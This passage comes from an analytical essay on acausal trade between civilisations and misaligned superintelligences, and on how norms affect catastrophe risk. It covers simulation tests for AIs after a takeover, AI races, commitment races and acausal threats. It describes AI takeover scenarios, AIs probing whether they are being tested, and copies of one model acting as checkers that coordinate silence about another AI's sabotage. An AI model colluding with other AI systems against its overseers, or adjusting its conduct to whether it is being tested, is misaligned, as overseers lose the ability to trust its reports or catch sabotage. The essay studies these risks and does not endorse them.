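For an AI that can spread through the universe, the loss from sparing humanity therefore depends almost entirely on how long humans delay it. Matolcsi thinks the delay might be short, because a careful AI would want time anyway to make sure its successors shared its goals, and it could build its factories on Mars.

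### A test the AI can't recognise

Matolcsi's version of the bargain uses simulations. Rolf Nelson suggested something similar on an online message board in 2007, and the idea appears briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Matolcsi's proposal, humans who have built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the universe run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. A misaligned AI that takes over one of these simulated societies passes the test if it does three things.

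1. It prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise doesn't harm the humans.
2. It changes its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It makes this change before it becomes much more intelligent, and before it tries to find out whether its world is a simulation.

If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

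An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't be sure it isn't taking this test. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. It should therefore spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being in such a test is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. The change to its code has to come early so that the AI will keep sparing people even after it works out that its world is real.

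The simulations also give causal reasoners a motive to spare humanity, which a pure acausal trade would not. If an AI may be in one of the simulations, its conduct may cause it to be rewarded.

Soares argued in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in all worlds would care about how many planets humans give it, not how many simulations they run. It would value a million simulations that each bring it ten planets the same as one accurate prediction that brings it ten million. Matolcsi agreed, but he thought the simulations were a low-resource precaution in case the first AI to take over reasoned less carefully. He also conceded that an AI might dismiss the idea of simulators, and counted this among the most serious ways his proposal could fail.

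Soares also doubts that anyone could fool a superintelligence about which world is real. It would have far more computing power in reality than its makers could put into a simulation, and it could check this by solving problems that require enormous amounts of computation. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations that people could run now, but not for those run by a civilisation that has settled many galaxies. Such a civilisation could even use real planets with fake stars overhead, and an AI that tried to check would fail the test.

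Another difficulty is that misaligned AIs could run simulations too. A commenter on Matolcsi's post noted that an AI that had conquered its universe could simulate its own early life and reward the copies that ignored humans. If misaligned AIs control most worlds, they could run far more simulations than the humans who succeeded at alignment. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs in them. An AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up several planets to change what happens to one, whereas some humans would.

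### Whether the payment depends on the AI's choice

Matolcsi was answering an earlier post by Soares, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argued that people wrongly expect AIs that are good at acausal reasoning to be friendly. Such an AI would cooperate with a similar AI in a prisoner's dilemma because it would get more of what it wanted that way. But it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the rock's move doesn't depend on the AI's.

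Soares thinks that people who build a misaligned AI would understand it too poorly to bargain with it. If they inspect the AI and guess that there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe, they might release it, because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than what they would get from a rival's AI. But an AI that meant to keep everything would look the same to them, so they would release that one too. The AI therefore gains nothing by sharing. For a real bargain, people would have to understand its mind well enough to release it only if it would later share the universe. Soares thinks that anyone who understood it that well could build an aligned AI instead.

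Asking for very little doesn't solve this problem. A single star is such a small part of the universe that even a tiny chance that the makers' decision depended on what the AI did later might seem to justify giving them one. Soares replies that a superintelligence could study what its makers did and become almost certain that they had been guessing. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, adds that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

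This is a convincing case against relying on a deal between an AI and the people who release it. It is weaker against the bargain between worlds, because the people who reward the AI are not the people who released it. The people rewarding it have an aligned superintelligence to help them work out whether a particular AI would spare its humans, so they can reward it only if it would.

The AI must also be able to predict whether distant humans would reward it for sparing people, and it may have to decide before it can predict this. A commenter on Matolcsi's post noted that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and immediately afterwards, when its predictions may still be poor. If its early actions don't depend on what distant humans would do, those humans have no reason to reward them.

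### Finding the right AIs and wanting to pay them

When a commenter on Soares's post suggested that successful branches might pay, Soares replied that they would struggle to work out what to pay with. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which kind had killed the people in other branches. This variety cancels out of the formula only if humans pay each kind of AI about as often as it occurs. If a kind is ten times as common in reality as among the AIs humans pay, they need to pay ten times the share to satisfy it.

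Matolcsi suggested that successful civilisations simulate how misaligned AIs arise and choose at random from the results. A commenter objected that there might be 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of AI, far too many for one civilisation to compensate. Matolcsi answered that each successful branch could use a quantum event to choose one kind, so every kind would receive compensation in some branch.

Some AIs might want things that decent people could not provide. An AI trained on human writing, for example, might have strong preferences about what happens to people, so giving it ten planets could be an atrocity. Matolcsi hopes that the simulators could usually find another reward it would accept, but he thinks compromise may sometimes be impossible, in which case the AI would have no reason to spare anyone.

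Soares also doubts that successful humans would want to give up resources in such a trade. If they want more happy people to exist, they can create them in their own universe, which takes fewer resources than getting a paperclip-maximiser to leave a planet alone in another. He thinks people could have more fun in one big universe than in two small ones, so dividing resources between worlds would waste some of their value.

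This objection succeeds on a strictly utilitarian view, and Matolcsi accepts that giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal for someone who wants the greatest total happiness. He would still give up the planets because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he expects other people to feel the same. Only a few such people would be needed. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in a hundred million of it, which is the most he thinks an AI would lose from a year's delay.

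People who now want to honor the bargain might change their minds after they succeed, when their own friends are safe. Matolcsi wrote his post partly to give future AIs evidence of people's intentions, and he promised to contribute if he ever had the resources and found no serious new objection. One commenter compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend any future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Such doubts weaken the bargain but don't necessarily end it. If an AI thinks simulators are only 50% likely to hand over the ten planets, it should spare humanity when its chance of being in a test is above 1 in 6, rather than 1 in 11.

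### When success is very rare

The bargain fails if humans solve alignment in too few worlds, and Soares suspects that this is the case. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment needn't believe that humanity solves it in 20% of branches. The difficulty of the problem might be a fact about computer science that is the same in every branch. Humanity would then succeed in nearly all branches or fail in nearly all of them, and the 20% would express uncertainty about which. If the problem is too hard, hardly any successful branches exist to rescue the others.

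Soares gave an extreme example in which humanity succeeds only if 75 even-odds quantum events all go the right way. The successful branches would then have a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, and even by trading everything they had, humans in those branches could barely obtain one star for humans in the other branches. He later explained that this figure was the threshold for obtaining a star, not an estimate of humanity's chances.

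The true weight also depends on how far back the successful branches separated from ours. Branches that separate just before an AI wins contain the same people, but nearly all those people are doomed. If the branches separated decades ago, different people will have been born by chance, and more of the branches may succeed. But their people would have less connection with us and many more failed worlds to choose from when deciding whom to save.

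The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used Soares's career to argue that 2⁻⁷⁵ is much too low for branches that separated a few decades ago. Suppose that Soares's work reduces the chance of an AI takeover by only one in ten billion. If the effect were much smaller, the work might not be worth his time. A tiny chance event around the time of his conception could have prevented his existence. So a small quantum event can change the outcome in at least one in ten billion branches, and 2⁻⁷⁵ is more than a trillion times smaller. Even a chance illness that made him miss a week of work would change the outcome in about one branch in ten trillion.

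This seems right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Greenblatt acknowledged that trade would be difficult if only one branch in ten billion succeeded. By the formula, those branches could buy a star with a negligible share of their resources, but to compensate the AI for even one year's delay, at the lower estimate, they would need about twice everything they have. Humans might then survive only if sparing them hardly slowed the AI.

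Matolcsi argues that any successful civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same proposal could run the simulations, even if it doesn't share our recent history. Soares replies that such distant civilisations would have countless fallen ones to choose from and might not rescue ours.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt developed this wider version of the bargain into a kind of mutual insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they can solve alignment would all follow the same policy. Those that succeeded would compensate the misaligned AIs that had taken over the others, provided those AIs spared their makers. A civilisation would join by being the kind that compensates these AIs if it succeeds, without having to sign anything or even work out the terms in advance.

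He compared this to a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. At age ten, each could agree to give up a millionth of that wealth if they became rich, in return for excellent health insurance if they stayed poor. Almost everyone would benefit from agreeing, although those who became rich would later gain slightly by breaking the agreement.

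The pool could work even if most member civilisations lost control to AI. Greenblatt understood Soares to think an AI takeover is about 85% likely. He argued that even if alignment turns out to be unusually hard, more than one in a thousand civilisations that look about as competent as ours should still keep control. If *s* is one in a thousand and *e* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the civilisations that kept control would need to contribute less than one part in two million.

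Soares replied that people don't share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Likewise, a competent civilisation could work out that it was likely to succeed and would then prefer to share insurance with others like it. Greenblatt answered that the time to join is in childhood, before anyone has started smoking. This depends on updateless reasoning, since a successful civilisation would have to honour a policy that no longer benefits it. Soares accepts that a good decision-maker sometimes honours such a policy, but he doubts that it would honour this one. In effect, the insurance is open only to civilisations that don't use their competence to evaluate it, and he thinks competent ones would distrust that condition and find better deals.

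His other worry is that the members of the pool may all fail together. In an invented example, a thousand civilisations each have a 15% chance of success. If their chances are independent, about 150 succeed, and it is practically certain that somebody can compensate the AIs. If they all face the same problem and are equally capable of solving it, there is an 85% chance that they all fail and nobody can compensate them. Greenblatt's figure of one in a thousand assumes that civilisations with similar prospects still differ enough for some to succeed. This is plausible for a large and varied universe, but nobody has any data on it.

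Soares had argued that civilisations offering the trade couldn't distinguish others that had really fallen from the far greater number that merely could have existed, so most of what they gave would go to AIs that never took over anything. Matolcsi proposed a bet on the question and, while they were settling its terms, persuaded Soares that this was wrong. For example, those offering the trade could get a real sample by watching for civilisations in their own region that were about to launch a misaligned AI. Soares accepted that an AI unable to tell whether it was in a simulation should take the trade, because AIs like it would control more in total as a result.

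Soares still thought the hope amounted to aliens buying humans from the AI. Aliens could appear and buy the makers' freedom instead of hiding and later rewarding an AI for sparing them. An AI might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case it met a buyer. Soares expected many of these buyers to act on their own whims rather than to honor an insurance policy, which would make the future strange more often than pleasant. But he conceded that the share who would act out of obligation was not vanishingly small.

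### What the survivors would have

Greenblatt complained that Soares's original post kept changing the question from whether an AI would spend a tiny fraction of its resources on humans to whether it would give them half the universe. Greenblatt agreed that acausal reasoning wouldn't get people half, but he defended a share of between one part in a million and one part in a trillion. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* is similarly about whether a superintelligence would spend "a substantial fraction of the universe on us", but an AI could refuse that and still leave people alive.

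Such a small share might keep everyone on Earth alive, but it would not give humanity a good future. Under Matolcsi's proposal, humans would keep one planet for at least a billion years, and an AI would step in whenever they were about to destroy themselves. The AI would take almost everything else, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

Survival could also take several forms. Matolcsi would give an AI the full ten planets if it left people alone, and less for each person it killed. He would still give two if it permanently left some free human population, or if it killed everyone but ran copies of their minds on computers. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. If living people hindered an AI too much, it might kill them and run the copies to get two planets.

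Matolcsi once hoped that a real AI with limited aims, such as one that only wanted to survive, might give the world back in response to simulators' offers. The simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to an aligned successor, offer a 50% chance if it merely spared humanity, and offer at most 25% if it harmed people unnecessarily. After reading the comments, he thought this less likely to work, because other simulators could make the same AI competing offers.

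A commenter on his post described acausal trade as a multiplier on humanity's success. Successful worlds can use what they control to help failed ones, but the trade doesn't increase the total that humans control across all the worlds. The trade therefore gives people no reason to work less on alignment, since the help has to come from worlds where that work succeeded.

The bargain also gives an AI little reason not to take over in the first place. An AI that spares humanity still gains almost the whole universe, and Matolcsi's test begins only after it has seized power. Matolcsi broadly agrees with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions. An AI that killed people while seizing power would lose part of its ten-planet reward, but it might accept that loss to get ahead of a rival. Matolcsi expects that it wouldn't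 attack Papua New Guinea with nuclear weapons for no reason, but the bargain wouldn't stop it from attacking the United States if that helped it win.

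## How better conduct translates into lower risk of catastrophe

Whether better conduct prevents a disaster depends heavily on how many people have to hold back. One refusal may stop a killing that needs five men, but if any one of a hundred laboratories could start a pandemic, all hundred have to behave well, year after year. The same improvement in each person's conduct would therefore do much more to prevent the killing than the pandemic.

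### When one actor is enough

A weakest-link risk is a danger that any one of many actors can bring about alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 independent actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, in a single year and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, over 50 years. The table shows what happens if every actor becomes safer.

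| Each actor's yearly chance | Risk in one year | Risk over 5 years | Risk over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 22% | 91.8% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.3% |

Halving every actor's chance of causing a disaster would be a remarkable moral improvement, and it would nearly halve the risk in any one year. A disaster within 50 years would still be 91.8% likely. The main benefit is that the average wait for a disaster would rise from about 10 years to about 20. The extra time could be enough if researchers were about to develop a vaccine, but not if the danger is permanent.

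The actors may also differ in how dangerous they are. If 99 of them each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and the last has an 8.6% chance, the total risk is still 9.5% a year. A norm that made the 99 perfectly safe but didn't affect the last would reduce the 50-year risk only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Acausal norms could easily have this problem, because thoughtful and cooperative people are probably the most likely to accept the arguments for these norms.

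Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and global governance. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

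Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A tiny fraction of people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would use it even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks that halving their number might reduce the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe.

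Halving the number of remaining bad actors prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed to cause it lies between half the old total and the full old total. That range covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of six tenfold steps, halving has about a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe. On a scale of three steps, the chance is about 10%. Changing motives works better while only a few specialists can use the technology, because their laboratories can screen them.

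People who all want to avoid a disaster may be more willing to do their part when everyone's effort is necessary. If ten households each maintain a section of fence around a shared flock, wolves get in through the worst section, so anyone who neglects a section wastes the others' work. Economists call this a weakest-link good. In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so people are tempted to leave the work to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

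However, the players moved one after another, which probably made it easier for them to match each other's efforts. Agents who cannot communicate are more like the players in Wolf's button game, where a little doubt can spread until everyone pushes the button. Free riding also does not explain the behaviour of someone who wants a catastrophe to happen.

### When several people must take part

A joint-action harm happens only if several people all take part. In a hypothetical killing that needs five people, each independently 90% likely to go along with it, the probability that it happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a norm lowers each person's likelihood to 70%, the probability falls to 0.7⁵, or 17%. If instead four people stay at 90% and the fifth drops to 10%, it falls even further, to under 7%. But stopping the killing is a best-shot good, meaning one refusal is enough, so each of the five may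 wait for somebody else to refuse.

Most of this protection disappears if the organiser can replace people who refuse. If he needs five people and can ask ten, the killing is almost certain when each is 90% likely to agree, and still 95% likely when each is 70% likely to agree. The organisers of past genocides usually had many more people to choose from.

The same arithmetic also applies to good projects. If five states must all ratify a safety treaty and mutual suspicion lowers each one's chance of ratifying from 90% to 70%, the treaty's chances fall from 59% to 17%. So a norm has to make people more willing to refuse harmful projects in particular, rather than projects in general.

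Many disasters combine the two structures. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. All five have to take part, but any one such team could cause the disaster. Imagine 100 teams in which each member is 25% likely to go along in a given year, giving each team about a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster (0.25⁵). Halving each member's willingness would reduce the 50-year risk from 99% to 14%. By comparison, halving the danger from each of 100 lone actors still left the risk at 91.8%.

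A technology that let one person do the work of five would therefore remove most of the protection that moral improvement could provide. Real conspirators also tend to recruit people who already agree with them, so refusals may be rarer than this calculation suggests.

### When actors behave alike

The analysis so far treats each actor's choice as independent of the others'. Acausal reasoning matters most when choices are correlated, and correlation affects the two kinds of danger in opposite ways. In the last column of this table, either everyone acts in a given year or nobody does.

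| | Independent actors | Actors who always behave alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 actors, 0.1% each, over 50 years | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| The same, with each chance halved | 91.8% | 2.5% |
| Five participants, 90% willing | 59% | 90% |
| Five participants, 70% willing | 17% | 70% |

A disaster has a hundred separate chances to happen each year if a hundred actors behave independently, but only one if they always behave alike. With the five participants, however, the safeguard was that one of them might act differently from the rest, which cannot happen if they all behave alike.

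Partial correlation lowers the risk less than full correlation does. If crises come one year in ten, and each of the 100 actors has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a crisis year and no chance in other years, each actor's average risk is still 0.1% a year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then 6.3% a year, compared with 9.5% for independent actors.

The risk also depends on whether a norm improves every actor slightly or works on either all of them or none. If an argument has a 50% chance of making all 100 actors permanently safe and a 50% chance of changing nothing, it halves the average actor's chance, as before, but the 50-year risk is about 50%, compared with 91.8% when each actor's chance is halved. For the five participants, an all-or-nothing argument reduces the risk less. An argument with a 22% chance of stopping all five lowers their average willingness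 from 90% to 70%, but the killing still happens 46% of the time, compared with 17% when each participant's willingness falls to 70%.

Arguments rarely persuade everyone, but copies of a single AI model might all accept an argument or all reject it. An acausal norm could therefore conceivably be better at preventing catastrophes that a single actor can cause when the actors are AI systems than when they are people.

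### Mistakes by people who mean well

Good motives don't remove a weakest-link risk if people can misjudge what is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider altruists who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing how to make a dangerous virus, but would do so only if it seemed good for everyone. If the step is harmful and each of *N* altruists has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for the 100 dangerous actors.

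In one example, the step has a true value of −1 and each agent's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent mistakenly takes the step 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one does so about half the time, and with 20 agents, 97% of the time.

The agents can correct for this without communicating. Each can assume that its decision matters only if all the others have decided against the step, and so demand a larger expected benefit before acting. If beneficial and harmful steps are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four agents should each act only when their own estimate is above 1. In the example, this reduces the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%, while somebody would still take a step with a true value of +1 about 94% of the time. Alternatively, each agent can imagine a majority vote among all those able to act, and act only if the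 vote would be in favour.

These rules are much like acausal norms, because each agent can work them out alone and they succeed only if the others follow them too. They may be the most useful way to apply acausal reasoning against catastrophe, since the agents already want the best outcome for everyone and need little extra motive to follow them.

The rules don't restrain anyone in the apocalyptic residual, and a well-meaning agent who overestimates how many others agree will misjudge how they would vote. The rules can also suppress valuable dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military situation in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote that included outsiders might have supported him. Agents who can't communicate would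 then also have to agree on who gets a vote.

### Which disasters have which structure

| Disaster | Who has to act | How much better conduct would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass killing | Many people together, though organisers can often replace those who refuse | A lot, if enough people refuse |
| Nuclear launch | Any one nuclear-armed state, and the people who carry out its order | A lot, if it changes a few governments |
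| Engineered pandemic | One person or a small team | Little, unless it reaches nearly everyone with the ability |
| AI race | Any of a few developers or states, each under pressure from the others | Somewhat, if it reaches all the leaders |
| Gradual damage | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Little, if the harmful act pays well |
| Accident | People who expect no harm | Very little, unless the norm demands caution |

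Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a change of attitude in a few governments could matter greatly. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which nuclear submarines were easy to track, so whichever superpower struck first could have destroyed the other's weapons and survived. Leaders with ordinary motives might then have attacked out of fear. He thinks the same situation would be much less alarming if the rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

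Altruism helps less when very many people each do slight harm. Bostrom considers an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the population. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2%, they would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

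AI races involve few actors, but fear of a rival can outweigh fear of a shared disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that rational leaders may prefer a 10% chance of human extinction to a 99% chance of losing a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that could build superintelligence. Each prefers to pause only if a catastrophe seems bad enough to cross its threshold. If neither state's threshold is crossed, they race, even though the result may be ruinous. A norm that made leaders count foreign deaths as well as those of their own citizens could make a catastrophe seem bad enough for a state to prefer pausing.

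*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth 2, and a catastrophe would take 50 from each side and is equally likely whoever wins. Winning is then better by 8, however likely the catastrophe is. The risk stops cancelling out if one competitor's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, so a norm should have the most influence on developers who believe their own restraint would make everyone safer.

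Preventing one kind of catastrophe may still leave the risk of others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks. To illustrate with invented numbers, five such risks of 5% each would give a 23% chance of at least one catastrophe, and eliminating one risk would reduce that only to 19%. The paper also notes that some risks may be anti-correlated. For instance, learning that a misaligned AI couldn't realistically seize power might make it more likely that people would misuse AI catastrophically.

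Accidents can happen without anybody knowingly breaking a norm. In 1954, the American nuclear device Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons, although scientists had calculated that it would be 6. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom points out that if that calculation had been the mistaken one, life on Earth would have ended.

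He then changes the story so that the scientists know there is a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and need ten more years to settle the question. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then ignited, the disaster would have been partly an accident and partly the result of a race. A norm of caution might persuade each side to wait, but only if each trusted the other to wait.

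### Racing to commit first

Acausal reasoning could also make catastrophe more likely. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do this at once, they crash. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), warned that advanced AI systems could race to make such commitments. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its choices will give in to a commitment that another agent has already made. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully.

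The outcome depends on whether an agent commits before or after it learns of the other's commitment. It could learn of that commitment by reasoning, so the agents don't need to be in contact. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because others are observing an agent's thoughts and it can't bluff. Becoming updateless adds to the danger, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

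*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but have different standards of fairness. Many years later they meet and end up at war. Suppose, for example, that they are dividing ten planets. The first values every planet equally, and the second has no use for more than five. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them five planets. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets 6⅔ planets and the second 3⅓. If each AI adopts the rule that favours it, together they claim 11⅔ planets, and their norms against bullying lead them to war even though each norm is reasonable.

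Yudkowsky replied that only foolish agents would get trapped like this. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and you think $5 is fair, you can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. They then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by committing to the higher demand. If the second AI answered a demand for 6⅔ planets in the same way, it would agree almost 75% of the time, which is much better than certain war but still leaves about a 25% chance of no agreement.

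Kokotajlo thought truly rational agents would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would. Another commenter, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory.

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an AI could resist acausal influence by waiting to simulate the other side until it had committed itself. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the solution might work, but only to keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

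### Acausal threats

Some people fear that a distant or future AI could threaten them acausally, by committing to punish anyone who worked out what it wanted and didn't provide it. Critch believes no powerful danger of this kind stands up to careful reasoning. He thinks people frighten themselves by imagining a single hostile partner instead of asking what agents in general would accept, as they should with any acausal norm. Agents could also use the embargoes he describes against those who make threats.

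Threats benefit the threatener only if enough victims give in. Suppose the threatener gains 4 when a victim gives in and loses 1 when a victim refuses and it carries out the threat. Threatening everyone then benefits it only if more than 20% give in. A widespread norm of ignoring threats could therefore protect even the few who would have given in. If the threatener can predict exactly who would refuse, it has no reason to threaten those people.

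Humans have an additional defence because they can't model a distant AI in enough detail to know its terms or whether it would keep to them. The AI would prefer humans to believe in the punishment without having to use any resources on it.

One LessWrong commenter accepted that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs existed and that argument no longer applied. An aligned AI that gave in to threats could lose resources that people needed. Another commenter guessed that extortion would take no more than 5% of usable resources and that trade would bring larger gains, but was wildly uncertain about both.

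A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* objected to its publication, asking whether Critch had first discussed the argument with other researchers and considered the unilateralist's curse. If the subject were dangerous, one author who mistakenly thought it safe could have spread it alone.

### AIs that cooperate against people

AI systems can also cause harm by cooperating with each other. Suppose a developer has five AI systems checking the work of a sixth, and each would keep quiet about sabotage half the time. All five would keep quiet about 3% of the time if they chose independently, but 50% of the time if they were copies that always chose alike.

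Copies of a model serving as checkers could coordinate on staying silent without exchanging messages, because each could treat its own silence as evidence of the others' silence. Most of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested already cooperated more with players described as similar. Better acausal reasoning would therefore make such systems more dangerous, unless the norm they shared also protected people. Choosing checkers from different developers should make their decisions less correlated, though different models could still reach the same conclusion by the same argument.

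### Relying on the norms too much

Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives could support other measures but would offer very partial protection at best. For a general defence, he looks to much stronger policing and global governance, though he acknowledges that both could have very serious downsides.

People who expected acausal norms to protect them might neglect other precautions, and a little neglect would cancel the benefit. Suppose safety measures stop 90% of attempts to cause a disaster, and a norm prevents a fifth of the attempts. Disasters then fall by a fifth. But if people relax the measures so that they stop only 87.5% of the remaining attempts, there are as many disasters as before (0.8 × 12.5% = 10%).
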